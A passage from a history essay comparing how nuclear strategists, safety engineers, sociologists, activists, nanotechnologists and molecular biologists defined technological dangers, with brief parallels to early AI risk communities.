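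In a recollection in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), Iklé wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon. Nobody had set off a nuclear weapon by mistake, but that gave limited reassurance. If crews handle weapons 10,000 times without a detonation, the true chance each time could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. By 1962, Goldstein and Miller could refer in *Accidental War* to 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion. They described some readers as satisfied with the military's precautions and others as alarmed by the failures.

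Iklé's team recommended that two people always control each weapon, that engineers fit coded locks, and that more sensors keep a warhead from arming until it had gone through the conditions of a real launch or drop. Iklé recalled that General Curtis LeMay had every recommendation carried out, but the records suggest slower progress. In October 1961 Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the engineering of American nuclear weapons, was still recommending a two-person rule and coded controls, according to the National Security Archive (2022). The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and President Kennedy did not order locks for the weapons in Europe until 1962.

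By then the danger of an accidental nuclear explosion was plain. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. As one left the aircraft, the forces on it pulled out the cords that began its arming sequence. Its parachute opened and its battery came on, but one switch, still set to "safe", kept it from exploding.

Wohlstetter and Iklé had the same employer, so their different training may explain why they studied different dangers. But the division was not strict, since Madansky was a mathematician and Wohlstetter devoted part of his essay to accidents. Wohlstetter saw that keeping bombers on higher alert against a surprise attack would make an accidental war more likely. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, also wrote about war by accident or false alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he thought the most important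 protection was a force that could survive an attack, which is very close to Wohlstetter's remedy. Schelling was concerned with incentives, and a government has less reason to act on a false alarm if it can safely wait. Iklé was concerned with who could get access to the bomb.

People with similar technical backgrounds also disagreed because they had different responsibilities. The military had to make sure that weapons would always work on command and never work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never dilemma". Sandia's engineers worried more about "never". When they called their sensors "goofproofers", Air Force officers told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel. In 1974 Sandia showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to make the case for retiring or refitting several types of bomb, and some of the officials were furious.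 These stories come from a history by William Stevens, who worked on safety at Sandia for about 30 years, so the officers might have told them differently.

### When the organisation is the danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further than Iklé. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually fail, however careful their operators are. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a failure in one department rarely causes failures in others, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

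A nuclear plant has both features. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought it was shut. Another reading suggested there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

Other researchers, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and were more optimistic. They thought organisations could run dangerous technology very reliably if leaders put safety first, trained people constantly and provided backups. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons. No nuclear war had started by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, so he searched formerly classified records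 for close calls.

One of them began at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight a guard saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. The intruder was probably a bear, according to Racket's retelling, *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could’ve Started Nuclear War*. The alarm set off others at nearby bases, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. Pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. They knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they had good reason to think war had started. As the aircraft began to move, an officer learned that the alarm was false, drove onto the runway and flashed his lights to stop them.

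These aircraft were meant to shoot down Soviet bombers, so launching them would not necessarily have started a war. But their pilots would have been flying at night with nuclear weapons, looking for bombers that weren't there. Each precaution made sense on its own, and the danger came from connecting them.

Backups could create new dangers too. The Air Force kept a B-52 flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In 1968 the B-52 crashed about seven miles from the base. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) points out that if the plane had hit the radar, the United States might have responded to an attack that had not happened.

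Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. The optimists can answer that in every case something stopped the sequence in time. Near misses show some safeguards failing and others working, and without an accidental war it is hard to say how close any of them came to causing one. Sagan's case is strongest where luck stopped the sequence, as at Thule, and where an organisation had a motive to play down a mistake and so learned little from it.

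### Why planners left out fire

During the Second World War, firestorms destroyed much of Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima. For decades afterwards, American planners still predicted the damage from nuclear weapons from blast alone, although fire from a large weapon will often destroy a wider area than the blast does. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden traced this omission to what the planners' organisations had learned to calculate.

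Air Force officers thought of bombing as destroying particular buildings with high explosive, so they hired structural engineers who understood how walls and roofs respond to pressure. After 1945 these engineers studied the ruins in Japan, measured the effects of weapons tests and wrote handbooks rating each type of building by its resistance to blast. Fire-protection engineers had predicted damage from incendiary raids during the war but had much less influence and research money afterwards. By the time anyone asked why the calculations left out fire, planners could say it was too unpredictable.

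That was partly true, because fires depend on the weather and on what is in the buildings. Eden answered that blast would also have looked unpredictable without decades of study. In the 1980s a group led by the physicist Harold Brode developed a way to predict fire damage, but planners nearly adopted it and then dropped it. Leaving out fire damage led planners to underestimate what each weapon would do and so to ask for more weapons than they needed.

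Individual scientists did know about heat. When RAND physicists drew circles on maps in 1951 to show what a hydrogen bomb would do, they marked heat as well as blast and radiation. Eden argues that knowledge has little effect on a war plan until somebody turns it into a routine. This is a clear example of what Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture would predict. Both kinds of engineer were overwhelmingly male, so their sex cannot explain why the danger one group studied entered the plans and the danger the other studied did not.

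### Strontium-90 and Women Strike for Peace

Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their bones. Wohlstetter mentioned it only in a footnote, while considering whether fallout from a country's own weapons would deter it from attacking. He supposed it might cause 20,000 extra deaths a year in a nation of 200 million, and called this "of an entirely different order" from a catastrophe that killed tens of millions.

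Women Strike for Peace made the same substance central to its campaign. On 1 November 1961, about 50,000 women in 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against nuclear testing, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Banding Together for a Nuclear Test Ban*. Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator, led them. Their placards read "Pure Milk, Not Poison". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, one group rented a fallout shelter, parked it at a shopping centre and handed out leaflets from it about the false security of shelters. Wohlstetter, by contrast, favoured civil defence, which he thought might help raise the number of survivors in an accidental war from 50 million to 120 million.

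The Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother* reports that more than 61% of Women Strike for Peace members were housewives and that most still had children at home. They were mostly white, middle-class and well educated, and some had been union or peace activists in the 1930s and 1940s. So they were less naive about politics than they seemed, and chose their language carefully. Amy Swerdlow, a member who became the group's historian, called this language "the mother tongue". It also protected them when the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned some of the women in December 1962, and the press was largely sympathetic. Their slogans therefore show the danger they thought would persuade people, which may not be the one they feared most.

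Men also noticed the danger of fallout. The physician Louise Reiss ran a survey in St Louis that measured strontium-90 in baby teeth, but the biologist Barry Commoner had helped to start it. The chemist Linus Pauling had organised a petition against nuclear testing that thousands of scientists signed, most of them men. Being a mother may have made the issue more urgent, but the evidence came from chemistry and medicine.

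In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. New Histories' *Volume 10* credits Women Strike for Peace with adding to the pressure for it. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said the main credit for moving the president belonged to the women, Pauling and the campaign group SANE, rather than to arms controllers inside the government. But the Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet governments, and a ban that excluded underground tests was much easier to verify than a complete one. The treaty greatly reduced fallout from testing, but the arms race went on because testing continued underground and neither side had to give up any bombers or missiles.

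### How defence intellectuals talked

In the 1980s Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, attended a summer programme on nuclear strategy and then spent a year at a university centre where defence analysts worked. She wanted to know how "sane men of goodwill" could plan for nuclear war. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes a professional language full of sexual images and of euphemisms such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians. Some of the sexual images were ordinary technical terms, such as "penetration aids" for decoys that help a missile get through enemy defences. Wohlstetter had used that phrase, apparently without joking.

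Cohn's most useful evidence is the change in her own thinking. As she learned the analysts' language, she came to enjoy speaking it and became less frightened of nuclear war. She also found that she could no longer ask some of her questions, because the vocabulary described what happened to weapons and had no good terms for what happened to people. If she used plain English, the analysts treated her as ignorant. She had arrived as a critic and begun to think like the men around her, which is good evidence for socialisation and against the idea that her sex gave her a fixed outlook.

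She could not show that masculinity caused the arms race, and she thought that explanation too simple. Her account covers only one centre and has no comparable group of women strategists, and sexual slang may reflect how men joke at work more than why they fear a surprise attack. A later essay of hers gives better evidence that ideas about gender affected which worries people would voice. A male physicist told her about a meeting at which colleagues were pleased that a revised calculation had lowered the estimate of immediate deaths from 36 million to 30 million. When he blurted out his horror at "only" 30 million, nobody answered, and he said he had felt like a woman.

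People who could not talk this way might also leave. Jim Lipp, who headed RAND's missile division, worked on the 1951 study of the hydrogen bomb. When he calculated that using the bomb on European battlefields would kill nearly two million people even in the best case, he almost vomited, and he quit the project after three weeks. His three colleagues carried on and briefed Washington. Lipp's departure from the project shows how selection could have shaped RAND's views, though one case does not prove that it did.

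### Discipline, employer and gender

| Group | Training | Position | Danger they stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND strategists | Mathematics, economics, physics | Air Force contractor | Surprise attack by a rational opponent |
| Iklé's team | Sociology, psychiatry, statistics | Air Force contractor | Accidental or unauthorised explosion |
| Sandia's safety staff | Engineering | Weapons laboratory | Accidental or unauthorised explosion |
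| Perrow and Sagan | Sociology, political science | Universities | Failures of whole organisations |
| Women Strike for Peace | Varied | Mostly housewives | Fallout from tests |

Most people in the first four rows were men, so something other than gender must explain why some feared an opponent and others feared an accident. Their views matched their training and responsibilities fairly closely. AI risk research has a similar pattern, since two political scientists introduced the idea of structural risk and many systemic threat models for AI draw on the social sciences. Both fields also had people who did not fit this pattern, such as Madansky and Schelling on nuclear accidents and Christiano and Critch on AI.

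The reasoning behind RAND's fear of surprise attack resembles the reasoning behind the lone superintelligence scenario. Wohlstetter asked what a capable opponent could do and warned against assuming that it would behave as its victims preferred. Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned in much the same way about an AI, although their AI was hypothetical, while Soviet planners and bombers already existed in 1958. People with mathematical training may be drawn to this style of reasoning, but it may also be a natural way to think about an intelligent adversary when nobody has seen the event in question.

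The effect of gender is harder to isolate, because Women Strike for Peace differed from RAND in almost every other way too. A better comparison is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, Albert's wife, who also worked for RAND. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she studied how the United States had missed the signs of a surprise attack. Her RAND colleagues feared such an attack above all, though she attributed much of the failure to the way organisations handle information. She was one woman, and her husband was the leading voice warning of such an attack, so her example shows only that a woman could share that fear.

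Gender probably mattered most by affecting who got which jobs. RAND employed few women as analysts, and nobody without a security clearance could check its estimates of how many bombers would survive. Women who wanted to change nuclear policy mostly had to do so from outside, where it was easier to argue about fallout, which any laboratory could measure in milk. Critics of AI risk groups also pointed to measurable harms, but secrecy does not explain their choice, because the early arguments about superintelligence were on public websites where anyone could reply.

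## Nanotechnology and recombinant DNA: which professions defined the danger

Nanotechnology is a closer comparison with AI than nuclear weapons are, because it involved some of the same people. K. Eric Drexler worked on nanotechnology for about thirty years before he joined the Future of Humanity Institute and proposed AI services as an alternative to a superintelligent agent.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described the assembler, a molecule-sized machine that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bonded where a designer wanted. An assembler could build a huge range of products, including another assembler. In one of his examples, each assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one becomes 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw material long before. Drexler warned that tough artificial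 "bacteria" able to feed on almost anything might escape, spread like pollen and destroy the living world within days. Enthusiasts called this the "grey goo" problem.

In both the grey goo and lone superintelligence scenarios, a single accident is enough to start a self-reinforcing process that moves too fast for anyone to respond. But the grey goo scenario doesn't require intelligence or hidden plans.

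### Programmers and chemists

Drexler and his then wife, Christine Peterson, founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, traces its first recruits to groups that campaigned for space colonies, especially the L5 Society. More than two thirds of L5's members were under 35, most were single men and about 70% had degrees. Foresight also drew programmers from Silicon Valley. The founders of the software companies Autodesk and Lotus gave money, as did ordinary programmers who had become rich when their employers went public. Peterson thought software people loved the idea of doing with atoms what they could already do with bits. In 1992 a publishers' association gave Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* a prize for the best book in computer science, rather than in chemistry or engineering.

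The people drawn to nanotechnology were much like the early AI risk groups, and many were as hopeful as the Extropians. Some wanted tiny machines to repair frozen bodies. Their background helps explain why they found self-replication plausible, but it doesn't explain why some feared it.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology differed from nuclear weapons because they could copy themselves and a small group might build them without rare materials. He compared this with his own work on computer networks, where runaway copying could at worst disable a machine or a network. Joy had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work. He stopped worrying until another physicist told him in 1999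 that molecular electronics had become practical. His programming experience helped him picture the danger, but he relied on physicists to judge whether it was real.

By then most scientists used the word "nanotechnology" for other things, such as new materials, very small particles and electronics. President Clinton announced a national research programme in January 2000, and according to McCray, its planners had largely ignored Drexler. One of its leading supporters was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. An assembler would need several manipulators to control all the atoms in a reaction, and these "fat fingers" would not fit into such a small space. The fingers would also be "sticky", because the atoms they picked up would bond to them and could not be released.

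*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about whether such machines could work. Drexler wrote that his machines neither had nor needed fingers to handle individual atoms. Atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to bring whole molecules together in the right position, as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler then said that his factories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction other than the one you want.

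Drexler and Smalley each thought the other had missed the main difficulty. Drexler wrote that Smalley's questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering", while Smalley complained that Drexler had gone back to "your mechanical world". Neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions assemblers could carry out, or how fast and accurately. Smalley had given good reasons for doubt, but American research policy had turned away from assemblers before anyone knew whether he was right.

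Smalley and Drexler were both American men with technical training, so nationality and sex cannot explain their disagreement. Age might have played a part, since Smalley was 60 and Drexler 48, but their letters are about chemistry and engineering.

### Money and respectability

Smalley had argued for a national research effort for a decade, and Baum reports that he believed talk of dangers threatened public support for it. He ended the exchange by describing a visit to schools near Houston, where pupils had written essays about nanotechnology. He read the best 30, and in nearly half of them the pupils assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The children's fear might be a reason to correct Drexler if he was wrong, but it was not evidence that he was.

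Companies had a more direct interest. In 2003 Congress was preparing a law to increase spending on nanotechnology, and one version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, told a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the molecular manufacturing study removed. The article is an opinion piece that favours Drexler, but the official's admission is good evidence that commercial interests helped to keep the question off the government's agenda.

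Drexler had a stake too, since he wanted the government to fund a large engineering effort. He used the danger as an argument for more research, and told Smalley that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming itself.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper that played down grey goo. Its main point, according to Drexler (2004) in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that manufacturing systems would be simpler and more efficient if they did not replicate themselves. A factory fixed to a desk can make more factories without any part of it being able to survive in the wild, much as a machine tool can make parts for other machine tools. Runaway replicators might still be possible, but someone would have to design them deliberately.

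Drexler's argument was about design and did not depend on a recent discovery. He says that *Engines of Creation* had already explained how a sensible engineer would build replicating assemblers, and that the public misread it. The timing therefore suggests that he was responding to the damage grey goo had done to his reputation, since by his account molecular manufacturing had become a taboo subject in the United States. That motive does not make his argument unsound, and it matters that the man who had popularised the danger now called it a distraction.

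He still considered the technology dangerous, but complained that talk of goo was drawing attention away from "strategic competition", meaning a race between countries to master molecular manufacturing. This danger involves many actors and does not depend on an accident with one machine. Bostrom had made a similar judgement in 2002, when he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of sudden disasters. Members of the original community could evidently revise their threat model, although few outsiders noticed.

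### From grey goo to toxic particles

A scientist writing in Physics World recalled that the Prince of Wales's remarks on nanotechnology in 2003 led to headlines about robots turning the planet into grey goo. A year later the prince compared nanotechnology with thalidomide, a drug that had caused birth defects, so his own worry had already shifted towards ordinary poisoning.

In June 2003 the UK government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy. But the working group's report of July 2004 called for regulation and more research on nanoparticles. It dealt with grey goo in a short annex.

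Five years later, the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009) collected 28 people's views on that report's effects. Anthony Seaton, a doctor who had served on the working group, recalled that its physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles, but nobody could do the same for the medical hazards because too little was known about how such small particles affect cells. The group had to "rack [its] brains" for possible harms, comparing carbon nanotubes, which can be long and thin, to asbestos fibres, and rounder particles to those in polluted air.

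Seaton and some of his colleagues already had experience and research grants in both subjects, so they naturally looked for harms they knew how to study. The harms could still be real. By 2009 researchers in Edinburgh had shown that some nanotubes behaved like asbestos, although nobody was known to have fallen ill from engineered nanomaterials. Seaton also thought the health risk was small compared with other problems competing for medical research money, and he remarked that any body set up to examine one issue will ask for more funding for it. He is a fairly credible witness because he was arguing against his own profession's interest.

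He also noticed that merely mentioning asbestos persuaded people that the working group was independent, although they expect a group from two national academies to side with the establishment. Toxicity was alarming enough to be taken seriously but ordinary enough for officials to regulate. Trade unions could also act on it, for example by asking employers for better ventilation, whereas they could do little about grey goo. ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) notes that the Trades Union Congress backed the working group and called for strong rules to protect workers from manufactured nanoparticles.

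The physicist Richard Jones regretted that toxicity had, in his view, crowded out discussion of what nanotechnology might do in the longer term. He blamed this on toxicity research starting late, which left the question of whether the materials were toxic open for years. David Santillo of Greenpeace put more of the blame on government and industry, which in his experience wanted only a highly technical debate about how to make the technology succeed. The working group had included people from philosophy, social science and campaigning organisations, so inviting them was not enough to keep wider questions under discussion.

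New evidence therefore explains part of the change. It justified paying attention to particles, which companies were already putting into products, and the chemists' arguments justified less confidence in assemblers. But neither was a reason to stop asking how molecular manufacturing would affect the balance of power if it worked. Work on that question depended on a small group in Palo Alto, and people with far more money and standing were not interested in it.

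### The biologists' moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. Biologists planning the experiments were the first to worry about it. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and the bacteria were a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

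In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, all men, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The signatories included people who had invented the new methods and had the most to gain from using them. Scientists generally respected the pause.

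About 140 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide how to end the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Most were molecular biologists. A few lawyers attended, and on the last evening they warned the scientists that an accident could lead to ruinous lawsuits. Journalists could come if they promised not to publish anything until the meeting was over.

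The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. They also wanted scientists to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so that a spill would do less harm.

| Risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted entry, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth | Putting genes from cold-blooded animals into weakened bacteria |
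| Moderate | Gloves, safety cabinets, lower air pressure than outside | Putting genes from mammals into weakened bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all air and waste | Making organisms that might cause severe disease or ecological damage |

They judged a few experiments too dangerous even for the strictest laboratories. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, dissented. He had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium without such rules.

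David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the meeting at the start that it would not discuss biological warfare or the ethics of altering human genes, which left the safety of laboratory work. That choice largely determined the meeting's answer, airlocks and weakened bacteria, which protect against accidents but do not stop a government that wants to make a weapon.

One of the working groups preparing for the meeting did raise military use, writing that it was perhaps the greatest danger of all and asking for a treaty to forbid it. A treaty banning biological weapons already existed and came into force a month after Asilomar. But the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was setting up a large secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make more dangerous germs. Military use, which the meeting left out, turned out to be a more serious danger than the one the biologists spent four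 days discussing, though they had no way of knowing about the Soviet programme and it is hard to see how they could have stopped it.

### The Cambridge hearings

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines for the scientists it funded. Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments in an old biology building that had an ant problem. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings.

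Vellucci had quarrelled with Harvard for years and enjoyed doing so again. He asked the scientists to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room were not experts. Residents and councillors raised questions that did not require a better estimate of how likely a germ was to escape. They wanted to know who would tell them about an accident, who would pay for the harm, why a university should decide what risks its neighbours had to take, and how scientists who wanted to do the experiments could be trusted to judge them.

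The scientists disagreed with one another in front of the council, which helped the residents. In July the council stopped the riskier work for three months, a pause it later extended, and appointed a board of local people to study the work. The members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. After about a hundred hours of meetings, they recommended letting the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's, with better training, checks on the bacteria and a community representative on the committees that supervised the work. The council made these rules law in February 1977.

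The board accepted most of what the molecular biologists said about the hazards, but the group of people with a say in controlling them changed. That agreement weakens the idea that different people would have produced a completely different threat model. However, the board had been asked about one laboratory in one city, so it could hardly have considered biological warfare.

### Did the scientists define the problem too narrowly?

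Critics had made this complaint before Asilomar was over. Members of Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists, sent the meeting an open letter asking for a larger role for the public and for laboratory workers. They had the same training as Berg and Baltimore but differed from them in their politics.

Susan Wright, a historian of science, developed the argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that leading biologists kept control of their field by turning a social question into a technical one they could answer themselves. She paid particular attention to the aftermath, including a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists reassessed the hazards while Congress was considering laws that many biologists disliked. They agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Some still thought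 that individual laboratory workers might be at risk, but the public heard mainly the reassuring conclusion. The NIH relaxed its rules over the next few years, as companies began to invest heavily in genetic engineering.

There is a strong defense of the biologists' narrow agenda. Berg wrote in a 2004 essay that gene therapy and deliberate misuse were still far off in 1975, whereas laboratories wanted to begin experiments within months. The narrow agenda also allowed 140 people to reach an agreement in four days. Scientists have since done an enormous number of these experiments without causing any known epidemic, which supports the decision to relax the rules. The Falmouth meeting also included experts on infectious disease, who knew how many separate abilities a germ needs before it can spread from person to person. Their profession made them less worried than the molecular biologists had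 been, and they seem to have been right.

The good safety record rebuts the charge that the biologists underestimated accidents, but not Wright's complaint about who chose the question. In 1978 the American government gave people from outside biology about a third of the seats on the NIH committee that oversaw the rules. By then the committee's job was to decide how to contain laboratory organisms, and the new members mostly argued about containment.

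### Who could change the question about AI

The biologists and chemists wanted to continue their research and needed public money for it, which gave them a reason to concentrate on dangers they could manage with a safety cabinet or a toxicity test. The early AI risk groups lacked that reason, since LessWrong's readers mostly ran no AI laboratories and lost nothing by stressing a danger that nobody knew how to contain. This difference may explain which dangers each field stressed better than age or sex does, since young men with technical training were common in all three fields. It is not the whole explanation, because Berg and his colleagues began by stopping their own work.

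Outsiders made the most difference where they had some control over the work, such as its funding or laboratories. The people who funded nanotechnology listened to chemists and companies, and the Cambridge council could keep a laboratory closed. In 2008 most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky, but they had no say over his institute's money, and donors later gave his side more of it. Political scientists brought structural risk into the field of AI risk after the Future of Humanity Institute had given them posts. Insiders could sometimes change the question without that kind of control, as Christiano and Critch did for AI and as Drexler tried to do for nanotechnology.

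In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, a deliberate reference to Berg's 1975 conference there on recombinant DNA. Economists, lawyers and philosophers attended alongside AI researchers, and the principles they endorsed covered an arms race in autonomous weapons, the sharing of AI's benefits and self-improving systems. The guest list and agenda were much broader than Berg's. But the principles were voluntary, whereas a biologist who ignored the NIH's rules could lose a grant.
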